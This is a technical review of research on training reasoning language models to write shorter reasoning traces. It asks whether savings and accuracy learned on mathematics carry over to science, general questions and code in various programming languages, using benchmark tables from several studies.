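They also tested whether training on short traces helps by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems, one with the shortest of ten traces for each problem and the other with a random one. The version trained on the shortest traces scored 57.9% on the mathematics tests, compared with 56.3% for the other, and used 5.8% fewer reasoning tokens. Both differences are small, so we can infer little from this result about methods that remove half the trace.

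### Where losses should appear first

If this account is right, compression should do the most damage on the hardest problems a model can still solve, especially when each step depends on the previous one. Contest mathematics fits that description, and the Kimi-style penalty reduced performance on it far more than on grade-school problems. Compression should also hurt a model's ability to trace a program's state through many operations, for the same reason. It should do the least damage on recall questions, except for the few that involve calculation. The effect on graduate-level science is harder to predict because those questions mix recall with multi-step reasoning.

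Shortening the reasoning should also hurt performance more when first attempts often contain mistakes, because checking matters more then. This could include work in programming languages the model knows less well, even when the underlying problem is no harder. A compiler or tests could do some of the checking, provided the model still runs them and has enough reasoning left to use the results.

Retraining a model to write shorter reasoning can also change what it knows or how it answers, which could hurt performance separately from the shorter reasoning itself. A large drop on simple recall questions would suggest this, because those questions need few written steps.

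## Does brevity learned on mathematics carry over to science, code and general questions?

Most compression training uses only mathematics problems, but people also use the trained models for science questions, code and everyday requests. In each of these domains, it matters both whether the model writes less and whether it still gets as many answers right. A model that keeps its accuracy on code may still be reasoning about code at full length, in which case its accuracy isn't evidence that shorter reasoning preserves ability.

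Brevity learned on mathematics may carry over to other domains. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, counted words of hesitation in a model's mathematical traces before and after compression, and found that "Wait" became 86% rarer and "But" 79% rarer. Neither word is specific to mathematics, so a model that has learned to use them less there may do so elsewhere. However, the training reward depended only on mathematical answers, so it could not discourage a model from dropping a useful check on a program.

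### Seven studies

Seven studies trained models to be brief, mainly on mathematics, and then tested them elsewhere:

- ExpThink gives the full reward only to correct answers close in length to the shortest correct one found so far, and half the reward to longer ones.
- LoCo, from Yuan and colleagues, trains on longer and shorter continuations of the same trace.
- Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, keep the original model's opening steps early in training, and penalise length less on problems the model often fails.
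- *SmartThinker* estimates the length at which an answer is most likely to be right, and penalises only correct answers that run past it.
- Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, mark the stretches of text in which the model was most confident, and discourage the rest once a response exceeds a length limit. One version of their method, TokenProbe, does this through the reward and the other through a separate term in the training formula.
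- Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a study from Amazon, penalise whatever a model writes after its first correct answer. Before that stage, their Adaptive-Answer version trains on the shortest correct responses, and Format-Adaptive-Answer on responses without a closing summary.
- Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, cut training traces at the point where a model without a reasoning phase could finish the problem.

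The table gives results before and after training. Token counts cover the whole output. MBPP contains short Python exercises, while CodeContests contains harder problems from programming competitions. LSAT questions come from the American law school entrance exam.

| Test | Method | Base model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | ExpThink | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8,514 → 3,259 | 16.0% → 25.4% |
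| | ExpThink | R1-Distill 7B | 7,289 → 2,871 | 35.2% → 47.2% |
| | PACE | R1-Distill 1.5B | 9,342 → 5,889 | 36.3% → 39.4% |
| | PACE | R1-Distill 7B | 8,011 → 5,346 | 49.3% → 49.9% |
| | Hint Tuning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 8,800 → 7,700 | 66.2% → 67.2% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 7B | 8,400 → 10,400 | 53.5% → 52.0% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 14B | 7,600 → 10,100 | 60.6% → 58.6% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 32B | 7,300 → 10,500 | 60.6% → 63.1% |
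| LiveCodeBench | ExpThink | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6,218 → 4,626 | 12.8% → 13.7% |
| | ExpThink | R1-Distill 7B | 6,509 → 4,538 | 19.2% → 20.7% |
| | PACE | R1-Distill 1.5B | 13,991 → 10,286 | 17.2% → 18.3% |
| | PACE | R1-Distill 7B | 11,723 → 8,110 | 35.0% → 36.8% |
| | SmartThinker | R1-Distill 1.5B | 10,668 → 7,658 | 24.2% → 25.4% |
| | SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 12,388 → 9,376 | 68.1% → 68.4% |
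| | Hint Tuning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,400 → 13,200 | 62.7% → 61.9% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 7B | 11,800 → 16,600 | 37.3% → 37.7% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 14B | 10,800 → 13,800 | 49.3% → 53.7% |
| | Hint Tuning | R1-Distill 32B | 11,100 → 13,000 | 56.7% → 66.0% |
| HumanEval | SmartThinker | R1-Distill 1.5B | 4,740 → 3,099 | 68.9% → 69.5% |
| | SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4,507 → 3,158 | 95.7% → 96.5% |
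| MBPP | LoCo | R1-Distill 7B | 3,403 → about 2,170 | 84.1% → about the same |
| CodeContests | LoCo | R1-Distill 7B | 14,900 → 11,413 | 18.5% → higher |
| MMLU | ExpThink | R1-Distill 1.5B | 1,680 → 622 | 38.8% → 44.2% |
| | ExpThink | R1-Distill 7B | 1,171 → 449 | 63.9% → 65.1% |
| | SmartThinker | R1-Distill 1.5B | 1,686 → 994 | 46.0% → 46.5% |
| | SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2,978 → 2,167 | 80.8% → 81.1% |
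| IFEval | PACE | R1-Distill 1.5B | 5,249 → 4,487 | 40.7% → 45.3% |
| | PACE | R1-Distill 7B | 1,570 → 1,167 | 60.2% → 60.8% |
| Mean of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, LSAT and GPQA | TokenProbe, separate term | Qwen3-4B | 4,401 → 935 | 59.6% → 60.6% |
| | TokenProbe, reward | Qwen3-4B | 4,401 → 1,179 | 59.6% → 57.7% |
| Mean of seven tests, three of them mathematics | Format-Adaptive-Answer | Qwen3-8B | 8,298 → 5,918 | 69.9% → 68.7% |
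| | Format-Adaptive-Answer | Qwen3-32B | 7,294 → 4,372 | 74.8% → 72.2% |

Scores from different studies are not comparable because the studies used different versions of LiveCodeBench and different settings. *SmartThinker* also counts MathQA as out-of-domain, but the table omits MathQA because its questions are mathematics.

### Savings shrink on code

The model wrote less after training in every row except six of the eight for Hint Tuning. Brevity learned on mathematics therefore usually carries over to other domains, but only partly to code.

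| Cut in output | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpThink, R1-Distill 7B | 62% | 61% | 30% |
| PACE, R1-Distill 7B | 56% | 33% | 31% |
| SmartThinker, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 41% | | 24% |
| LoCo, R1-Distill 7B | 42–45% | | 23–36% |
| Adaptive-Answer, Qwen3-8B | 25–36% | 25% | 11% |
| Format-Adaptive-Answer, Qwen3-8B | 32–50% | 32% | 8% |

The code column refers to LiveCodeBench, except for LoCo, where it covers three tests. Someone who estimated the cost of programming work from PACE's 56% saving on mathematics would expect to pay for 44% of the original tokens, but would actually pay for 69%.

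The length of the program itself, which training does not shorten much, explains little of the gap. If a 12,000-token response contains a 600-token program, halving the reasoning still cuts the total by 47.5%.

Code might also need more of its reasoning than mathematics does. However, DTSR, the training-free stopping method, more than halved Qwen3-8B's output on LiveCodeBench with little loss, so much of that model's reasoning on programming problems was removable. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the small savings on code to the training data. In their tests, savings were also small on LongBench v2, which asks about long documents (12% and 14%), but large on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge (30% and 45%). Short factual questions may resemble mathematics problems more closely than questions about long documents do, since both have a brief final answer that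 the model can reach and then recheck.

### How well accuracy held

Accuracy mostly held where output got shorter. All six scores for PACE rose, by 0.6 to 4.6 points. Feng and colleagues averaged 16 runs per question, so chance variation between runs should be about a point or less on GPQA Diamond. They are also the only one of the seven groups to report a test of instruction following, IFEval. On that test, the 7B model's output shrank by 26% and its score rose slightly, while the 1.5B model's output shrank by only 15% and its score rose by 4.6 points.

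SmartThinker's scores also rose on every test, mostly by less than a point. Neither SmartThinker nor ExpThink lowered accuracy on MMLU, so there is no sign that the training reduced the models' knowledge.

LoCo kept R1-Distill 7B's accuracy on MBPP and raised it on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. Yuan and colleagues also tested TokenSqueeze, an earlier method whose mathematics-only training set they reused for LoCo. TokenSqueeze shortened output on MBPP by about as much as LoCo did (35% against 36%), but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.4%, compared with a loss of 0.7 points on MATH-500. A method that barely lowers accuracy on mathematics can thus lower it more on simple programs, although MBPP scores varied by about 2 points between samples.

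One version of TokenProbe raised average accuracy on four general tests by 1.0 point, and the other lowered it by 1.9 points. The version that gained accuracy also cut more text, so the size of the cut does not explain the loss. The average does not show whether the loss fell mostly on one test. Zeng and colleagues did not test code, which they name as a next step.

In Amazon's study, Format-Adaptive-Answer cut the output of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by 40% and its average accuracy by 2.6 points. It cut Qwen3-8B's output by 29% and its average accuracy by 1.2 points. (These losses are from the paper's results table; its abstract gives 2.5 and 1.6 points.) R1-Distill 7B's output shrank by 26%, while its average accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

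The contrast between these models fits ThinkPrune's results, in which only the models that had already gone through reinforcement learning lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-32B is the only model in Amazon's study that had already gone through such training. Evidence from R1-Distill models may therefore understate the risk of compression for models that companies have already trained heavily.

### A gain from below chance

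The most striking accuracy gain in the table is ExpThink's on GPQA Diamond, from 16.0% to 25.4%. Random guessing on this four-option test would score 25%, so the original model scored well below chance and the compressed one only just reached it. Bian and colleagues nonetheless take the gain as a sign that models reason too much on questions that depend on knowledge.

A model can score 16% if many of its responses contain no usable answer, because it ran out of tokens or did not state its choice in the expected form. Even if the model had only been guessing, that score would mean that about a third of its responses had no usable answer. If this explains the score, shorter reasoning helped the model finish and state an answer. A user with the same token limit would benefit, but this does not show that the model became better at science.

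Other groups' measurements of the same uncompressed models support this explanation:

| Uncompressed model, GPQA Diamond | ExpThink paper | PACE paper | Hint Tuning paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 16.0% | 36.3% | |
| R1-Distill 7B | 35.2% | 49.3% | 53.5% |

ExpThink's compressed models scored 25.4% and 47.2%, lower than the uncompressed models in the other papers. On MMLU, ExpThink raised the 1.5B model's score from 38.8% to 44.2%, which is still below the 46.0% that *SmartThinker* measured for the model without compression. Bian and colleagues tested the original and compressed models in the same way, but a matched baseline is not enough if the test setup understates the original model's ability.

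TokenProbe's results may have a similar problem, because Zeng and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens. The original Qwen3-4B averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME, so many of its responses must have been at or near the limit. It wrote less on the four general tests, but some of its longest responses may still have been cut short. With a higher limit, the original might have scored better, which would make the compressed versions look worse by comparison.

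### When brevity does not carry over

Hint Tuning shortened the output of all four models on mathematics, by 27% to 35% on average, but on science and code it shortened only that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The other three, all R1-Distill models, wrote 17% to 41% more on LiveCodeBench and 24% to 44% more on GPQA Diamond. Their accuracy mostly held or rose, but since their outputs were longer, this is no evidence that they could do the same work with less reasoning.

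Fan and colleagues see this as a strength because they believe the model shortens its reasoning only on familiar kinds of problem and otherwise reasons more fully. Their own comparison suggests a simpler explanation. They also fine-tuned each model on 1,000 unshortened traces, and the table shows how both kinds of training changed output length.

| | LiveCodeBench, Hint Tuning | LiveCodeBench, full traces | GPQA, Hint Tuning | GPQA, full traces |
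|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −24% | −16% | −13% | −14% |
| R1-Distill 7B | +41% | +27% | +24% | +14% |
| R1-Distill 14B | +28% | +12% | +33% | +32% |
| R1-Distill 32B | +17% | +6% | +44% | +27% |

Hint Tuning and training on full traces changed the length in the same direction in all eight cases. The extra text in the R1-Distill models therefore probably comes from fine-tuning on new traces of any kind, not from a learned caution about unfamiliar subjects. The largest gain in accuracy probably has the same explanation, since Hint Tuning raised R1-Distill 32B from 56.7% to 66.0% on LiveCodeBench and training on full traces raised it to 65.7%.

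On mathematics, training on full traces left the average output of the R1-Distill models about as long as before, or slightly longer, while Hint Tuning shortened it by about a third. The models had learned this brevity on mathematics, and it did not carry over to other domains.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the only case in which Hint Tuning shortened reasoning on every benchmark, and its largest losses were in mathematics. Its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 71.3% to 59.4%, with 42% fewer tokens. It lost 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench and gained 1.0 on GPQA Diamond, with much smaller reductions in tokens. Results can therefore look better outside the training domain simply because the reasoning is shortened less there.

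#### The same cut costs more on science

Fan and colleagues also tried an instruction in the prompt that asked the model to think within 8,000 tokens. This involves no training, so it applies equally to every domain. It happened to cut the R1-Distill models' output by similar amounts on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, which allows a fairly direct comparison between the two:

| | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | GPQA: tokens | GPQA: accuracy |
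|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | −27% | −1.6 points | −23% | −7.0 points |
| R1-Distill 14B | −26% | −0.7 points | −28% | −7.6 points |
| R1-Distill 32B | −31% | −1.2 points | −33% | −3.5 points |

Shortening the reasoning by the same proportion lowered accuracy several times as much on graduate-level science as on mathematics. One likely reason is that checks matter more in science, since these models solve over 90% of MATH-500 but only 54% to 61% of GPQA Diamond.

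The exact sizes of the accuracy losses are uncertain. Fan and colleagues describe taking 16 responses per problem, but all their GPQA scores are whole multiples of 1/198, as they would be if each model answered each of the test's 198 questions once. If so, chance could move a score by 3 or 4 points. But all three models lost accuracy, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the losses.

### Does any method win everywhere?

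Comparing methods across papers is unreliable because even the uncompressed model's score varies so much. Running several methods under the same conditions is better, as Bian and colleagues did with ExpThink and five other reinforcement learning methods. The table gives their results for R1-Distill 7B. The last column is the mean of the three relative changes in accuracy.

| | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | Mean change |
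|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 19.2% | 35.2% | 63.9% | |
| LC-R1 | 16.1% | 40.8% | 63.4% | −0.3% |
| Laser | 21.0% | 44.1% | 65.1% | +12.3% |
| AutoThink | 22.0% | 37.9% | 57.4% | +4.1% |
| AdaptThink | 20.3% | 38.3% | 63.2% | +4.5% |
| JET | 20.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% | +7.0% |
| ExpThink | 20.7% | 47.2% | 65.1% | +14.7% |

ExpThink has the best average, but AutoThink did better on code and Laser equalled ExpThink on MMLU. The averages also hide losses. AutoThink's average change is positive, although its MMLU score fell by 6.5 points. LC-R1's average change is close to zero, but its code score fell by about a sixth, while its score rose on GPQA Diamond, where the low baseline makes gains easy.

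LC-R1's result on the 1.5B model is an even clearer case. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.8% to 9.5%, a retention ratio of 0.74. The mean change was still +7.8%, because the GPQA score rose from 16.0% to 23.0%. That counts as a 44% gain, although both scores are below chance.

The 1.5B results show that other methods besides Hint Tuning can also lose their savings outside mathematics. Laser, AdaptThink and JET shortened the model's output by 29% to 57% on mathematics but lengthened it by 2% to 10% on LiveCodeBench. JET's accuracy on LiveCodeBench also fell, from 12.8% to 11.6%.

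No method is best overall in other comparisons either. *SmartThinker* ranks several compressed 1.5B models on each MMLU subject, and its own method comes first in 42% of subjects, more than any other. In Amazon's study, Adaptive-Answer was among the best methods on mathematics and CommonsenseQA, but on LiveCodeBench and LongBench v2, training with a simple token limit gave shorter output and higher accuracy.

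*EffiReason-Bench* (2025) compares seven methods on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one protocol and tests of mathematics, commonsense and logic. The best method depended on the size and type of model and on the difficulty of the task. The benchmark does not cover code or graduate-level science, so it cannot show which method is safest there.

### How far the evidence reaches

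Almost all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, many of them R1-Distill models from early 2025. The results for the two 32-billion-parameter models are not very reassuring, because one wrote more outside mathematics after Hint Tuning and the other lost 2.6 points on average in Amazon's study. Companies' main models are much more capable than the models tested and have had far more reinforcement learning.

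The small gains in accuracy may also come from the additional reinforcement learning rather than from brevity. *SmartThinker* attributes its gains outside mathematics to better reasoning paths rather than extra practice at mathematics, but its out-of-domain table has no version trained on the same problems without a length term. Bian and colleagues leave such a comparison to future work. Amazon's study included one, using training with a 16,000-token limit as ordinary reinforcement learning. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that this training did better than their own methods on LiveCodeBench and LongBench v2 by a measure that combines accuracy and length.

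In all seven studies, the developers of the new method chose the tests and produced its results. Few of the studies test a domain more than once. The science test is nearly always GPQA Diamond, whose 198 questions cover three subjects, so a loss in one subject could easily go unnoticed. The tests of general questions are mostly multiple choice. None of the tests measures how well a compressed model writes an essay, summarises a report or gives advice, and *SmartThinker* acknowledges that its effect on open-ended questions is difficult to assess.

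The programming results are narrower still because they all concern Python. Even for CodeContests, Yuan and colleagues' prompt asks for a Python solution.

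## Does less reasoning hurt some programming languages more than others?

The seven studies that trained models on mathematics to reason more briefly tested programming only in Python, so their results may not hold for other languages. Shorter reasoning might omit steps that matter more in some languages, such as working out which part of a Rust program is responsible for a piece of memory. The training might also directly weaken the model's ability in a language, because it changes the model's weights using examples that contain none of that language.

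### Why Python cannot stand in for the rest

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) poses the problems of LiveCodeBench in 12 languages: Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Rust, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala. Some LiveCodeBench problems ask for a function that the grader calls directly, which works only in Python. *Multi-LCB* converts these problems so that each program reads and prints plain text. For example, the Python table `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes three lines of input: `2` for the number of rows, then `1 2 3`, then `4 5 6`. Programs in any language can read those lines, so the same hidden tests can grade all 12 versions. The prompts are identical except for the name of the language.

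The main results cover problems published between February and May 2025, because models scored higher on older problems that may have been in their training data. The scores are pass@1 averaged over ten runs, and they are consistent with a set of 131 problems. The table shows scores for six reasoning models in six of the 12 languages. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is from NVIDIA.

| | Python | C++ | Java | Ruby | Rust | Scala | Mean of all 12 |
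|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 55.3% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 35.6% | 48.6% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 18.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 22.7% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 39.4% | 22.2% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 20.2% | 7.0% | 22.0% |
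| R1-Distill 14B | 41.8% | 16.3% | 24.9% | 34.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 16.8% |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% of the problems in Python but only 2.8% of the same ones in Rust. Qwen3-32B scored 7 points lower in Python but 37 points higher in Rust. Even Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model that does not reason before answering, solved 24.7% in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues found the widest gaps between languages in models without explicit training in several languages, and they suspect that reasoning training in particular relies too heavily on Python.

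The gap can also appear between two strong models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 3 points higher than gpt-oss-120b in Python but 23 points lower in Rust.

The R1-Distill rows matter most for compression research, because it often uses these models. R1-Distill 14B solved about 5 of the 131 problems in Rust. If compression made the model fail one of those five, its retention ratio for Rust would fall to 0.8. If it failed all five, its mean score over 12 languages would fall by only 0.3 points. Testing whether compression harms Rust requires a model that can write Rust competently before compression.

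Some of the low scores may have little to do with programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type declarations added. A recurring fault in reading the input or formatting the answer would explain the gap better than weak JavaScript ability would. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that models may fail for such reasons.

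### The same model at two effort settings

An effort setting allows a fairly clean comparison, because the weights, problems and graders stay the same while the amount of reasoning changes. It also partly resembles brevity training, since the developer has trained the model to reason less at the low setting.

Ivanova and colleagues ran both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models at medium and low reasoning effort, but they did not compare the two settings language by language. The drops and retention ratios below are this report's calculations from their scores.

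| | gpt-oss-120b, medium → low | Drop in points | Ratio | gpt-oss-20b, medium → low | Drop in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% → 56.0% | 15.1 | 0.79 | 63.6% → 46.2% | 17.4 | 0.73 |
| C++ | 72.3% → 55.4% | 16.9 | 0.77 | 65.7% → 47.9% | 17.8 | 0.73 |
| Java | 70.4% → 56.8% | 13.6 | 0.81 | 62.7% → 46.3% | 16.4 | 0.74 |
| Go | 69.9% → 51.8% | 18.1 | 0.74 | 59.9% → 42.6% | 17.3 | 0.71 |
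| JavaScript | 70.5% → 55.9% | 14.6 | 0.79 | 61.9% → 45.1% | 16.8 | 0.73 |
| TypeScript | 70.3% → 55.6% | 14.7 | 0.79 | 61.8% → 42.7% | 19.1 | 0.69 |
| C# | 57.3% → 45.7% | 11.6 | 0.80 | 52.4% → 41.2% | 11.2 | 0.79 |
| Rust | 70.5% → 56.0% | 14.5 | 0.79 | 61.9% → 42.0% | 19.9 | 0.68 |
| Ruby | 70.2% → 53.0% | 17.2 | 0.75 | 61.7% → 44.7% | 17.0 | 0.72 |
| PHP | 66.1% → 53.4% | 12.7 | 0.81 | 60.5% → 45.8% | 14.7 | 0.76 |
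| Kotlin | 71.0% → 55.8% | 15.2 | 0.79 | 62.4% → 46.3% | 16.1 | 0.74 |
| Scala | 54.1% → 42.2% | 11.9 | 0.78 | 43.1% → 29.2% | 13.9 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 67.8% → 53.1% | 14.7 | 0.78 | 59.8% → 43.3% | 16.5 | 0.72 |

Low effort reduced scores by at least 11 points in every language for both models, so on contest problems it removed a good deal of reasoning that the models needed. The smaller model's scores fell more on average.

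The most affected language differed between the two models. The larger model lost most in Go and the smaller one in Rust. In the larger model, the loss in Rust was slightly smaller than average.

The languages also rank differently by points lost than by retention ratio. In the smaller model, Scala lost fewer points than any language except C#, but it started at only 43.1%, so its retention ratio of 0.68 ties with Rust's for the lowest. At that ratio, the model writes nearly a third fewer working Scala programs.

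Ivanova and colleagues repeated both settings at two higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of tokens more random. The same subtraction gives these extremes:

| Temperature | gpt-oss-120b, largest drop | gpt-oss-120b, smallest drop | gpt-oss-20b, largest drop | gpt-oss-20b, smallest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Go, 18.1 | C#, 11.6 | Rust, 19.9 | C#, 11.2 |
| 0.6 | TypeScript, 17.3 | Python, 12.3 | JavaScript, 20.1 | Scala, 9.9 |
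| 1.0 | JavaScript, 17.4 | Python, 10.9 | Java, 20.2 | Scala, 9.0 |

Five different languages rank worst across six comparisons. Python's drop in the larger model ranges from 10.9 to 15.1 points. That spread is as wide as many of the differences between languages, so some of those differences are probably due to chance. Pooling the scores at the three temperatures gives retention ratios of 0.76 to 0.82 for the larger model and 0.69 to 0.77 for the smaller one.

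At least for these two models, Python results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model does in another language, but a tolerable guide to the average loss from lower effort. Over the three temperatures, the larger model lost 12.8 points in Python and 14.6 on average over all 12 languages. The smaller model lost 17.0 points in Python and 16.8 on average.

The comparison is limited because *Multi-LCB* gives no token counts for the two settings, so we can't tell how much shorter the reasoning was, or whether the models cut it as much in Go as in Python. It also has no results for the high setting. Ivanova and colleagues list 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the models, as the models' approximate training cutoff. If the models had seen some of these problems in training, they would have needed less reasoning to solve them, and the true loss in performance from low effort would be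 larger than the results show.

### Finding a method and writing the program

A likely reason for the even losses is that the main difficulty in contest problems is finding the method, which is the same in every language. For example, a problem might ask how many integers up to 4 trillion have exactly nine divisors. The solver has to notice that such a number is either the eighth power of a prime or the product of the squares of two different primes. None of the 12 languages makes this easier to notice, and the program is short in all of them once the solver has noticed it.

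The types of error fit this account. Ivanova and colleagues found that the largest source of failure in almost every model and language was wrong answers, where the program ran but printed the wrong result. Compilation errors were more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python, but they added to the wrong answers rather than replacing them.

A simple model separates the two kinds of failure. Let *a* be the chance that the model finds a sound method, and *w* the chance that it turns a sound method into a working program in a given language. The chance of success is then

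$$p_{\text{language}} = a \times w_{\text{language}}$$

If less reasoning lowers only *a*, every language keeps the same share of its score, and languages with a low *w* lose fewer points. The gpt-oss-120b scores allow a rough check, with Python as the reference. At medium effort, Scala scored 54.1% and Python 71.1%, a ratio of 0.76. At low effort Python scored 56.0%, so Scala should score 0.76 × 56.0 = 42.6%. It scored 42.2%. For C#, the predicted score is 45.1% and the measured score 45.7%. Predictions made this way are within 3.3 points of the measured score for every language in both gpt-oss models. The largest error is for Go in gpt-oss-120b, where Go scored lower than predicted.

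The results for repeated attempts support the same conclusion. The table compares the share of problems gpt-oss-120b solved in a single attempt with the share it solved at least once in ten attempts.

| | Medium, one attempt | Medium, ten attempts | Low, one attempt | Low, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 73.3% |
| Rust | 70.5% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 71.8% |
| C# | 57.3% | 84.0% | 45.7% | 68.7% |
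| Scala | 54.1% | 84.0% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Mean of all 12 | 67.8% | 86.2% | 53.1% | 71.7% |

At medium effort, Scala trails Python by 17 points on one attempt but by only 3 on ten. This suggests that the model can usually write the Scala program but makes mistakes more often than in Python. Retrying does much less to make up for low effort, which trails medium by 14.7 points on one attempt and 14.5 on ten. Ten attempts at low effort solved only slightly more problems than a single attempt at medium.

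Part of the weakness in C# and Scala may come from the test software. The appendix to *Multi-LCB* lists Scala 2.11.8, from 2016, and Mono, an old system for running C#, while the main text mentions the much newer .NET 8. A program that uses recent language features would fail on an old compiler however long the model reasoned. That would lower *w* without affecting *a*, and would make the point losses in C# and Scala look smaller than they are on a modern system.

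The account applies to contest problems. If a task is hard because of the language itself, such as sharing memory safely between parts of a Rust program, more of the reasoning would go into *w*. Shorter reasoning could then hurt performance in that language more than in the others.

### When the training differs as well

*Multi-LCB* also includes two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained to reason before it answers and the other to answer directly. The gap in performance between them varies greatly by programming language.

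| | Reasoning version | Direct version | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 62.5% | 19.5% | 43.0 | 0.31 |
| JavaScript | 67.0% | 26.4% | 40.6 | 0.39 |
| Python | 74.0% | 43.8% | 30.2 | 0.59 |
| Rust | 47.7% | 39.5% | 8.2 | 0.83 |
| Ruby | 49.4% | 41.5% | 7.9 | 0.84 |

The direct version kept 84% of the reasoning version's score in Ruby but 31% in TypeScript. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair shows a similar spread, from 7 points in Ruby to 31 in JavaScript. In the gpt-oss models, retention differed by at most about 11 percentage points between any two languages at the temperature used in the first comparison.

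Leaving out the reasoning altogether is a much larger change than lowering the effort, which may explain some of the difference, but it does not easily explain why Ruby and TypeScript are at opposite ends. Differences in training probably explain more of it. The reasoning version was oddly weak in Ruby and Rust compared with its own Python score, and the direct version was oddly weak in JavaScript and TypeScript.

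This suggests that retraining a model to reason briefly is more likely to harm a particular language than shortening the trace alone. Users who lower the effort setting can expect a loss across languages. Fine-tuning on short mathematical traces, however, changes the model's weights and could change its relative performance across languages in ways that developers would miss if they tested only Python. This is an inference, since neither Qwen3 comparison tests training for brevity.

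### Short plans and long traces in 12 languages

Another way to vary the amount of reasoning is to hand it to the model ready-made. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, gave six models programming problems with different kinds of reasoning attached. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to GPT-5. The main conditions were:

- a direct answer, with no reasoning supplied;
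- a short plan by GPT-5 Mini, which broke the problem into subtasks and put them in order;
- a short structured outline, also by GPT-5 Mini, organised around the sequences, branches and loops of the program;
- a long trace by DeepSeek-R1, with alternatives and self-correction.

The plans and outlines took 200 to 700 tokens per problem, about a tenth of the 2,000 to 7,000 in R1's traces. The test was HumanEval-XL, which contains HumanEval's short function-writing problems in many programming languages. Scores differ by multiples of 1.25 points, so each language apparently had 80 problems.

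The table averages the published scores of the six models. The last column shows how accuracy changed when a short plan replaced a long trace.

| | Direct | Short plan | Long trace | Change, long to short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 67.7% | 79.2% | 75.8% | +3.3 |
| Go | 60.4% | 57.5% | 59.6% | −2.1 |
| Java | 79.0% | 84.0% | 81.9% | +2.1 |
| Kotlin | 79.4% | 85.4% | 90.4% | −5.0 |
| Scala | 67.5% | 76.3% | 79.0% | −2.7 |
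| Swift | 59.4% | 71.0% | 73.5% | −2.5 |
| TypeScript | 82.5% | 89.8% | 86.7% | +3.1 |
| JavaScript | 82.5% | 89.6% | 92.1% | −2.5 |
| Perl | 76.9% | 79.8% | 86.5% | −6.7 |
| PHP | 62.9% | 65.8% | 69.2% | −3.3 |
| Python | 63.8% | 65.4% | 69.0% | −3.5 |
| Ruby | 74.8% | 86.7% | 77.9% | +8.8 |
| Mean | 71.4% | 77.5% | 78.5% | −0.9 |

The short plan lowered scores by less than a point on average, but it lowered them by 6.7 points in Perl and raised them by 8.8 in Ruby. It did worse in Perl for five of the six models and better in Ruby for all six. The paper's text lists Ruby among the languages in which long traces did best or nearly best, but its tables show the opposite.

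However, all six models probably received the same traces, so a flaw in R1's reasoning about Ruby would have hurt the results of all six. The difference between the columns also reflects which model wrote the text, not just its length, because GPT-5 Mini wrote the plans and R1 wrote the traces.

#### Does the type system matter?

Jin and colleagues grouped the languages by type system. In statically typed languages, such as Java and Go, the compiler checks for mistakes like using text where a number is needed before the program runs, while in dynamically typed languages, such as Python and Ruby, these mistakes appear only while the program is running. Jin and colleagues argue that short, structured reasoning suits static languages better because a plan can specify the types in advance.

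Averages recalculated from their tables show a modest difference between static and dynamic languages. Short plans raised accuracy over direct answers by 6.8 points in the seven static languages and by 5.3 in the five dynamic ones. Long traces raised it by 7.3 and 6.8 points, respectively.

The effect of reasoning length varies far more within the static and dynamic groups than between them. Among static languages, a short plan raised the average by 11.7 points in Swift and lowered it by 2.9 in Go. Among dynamic ones, it added 11.9 points in Ruby and 1.7 in Python. Whether a language is static or dynamic is therefore a weak predictor of how much reasoning its programs need. The *Multi-LCB* results support this, since the static languages Go, Rust and C# include both the largest and the smallest drops at the main temperature.

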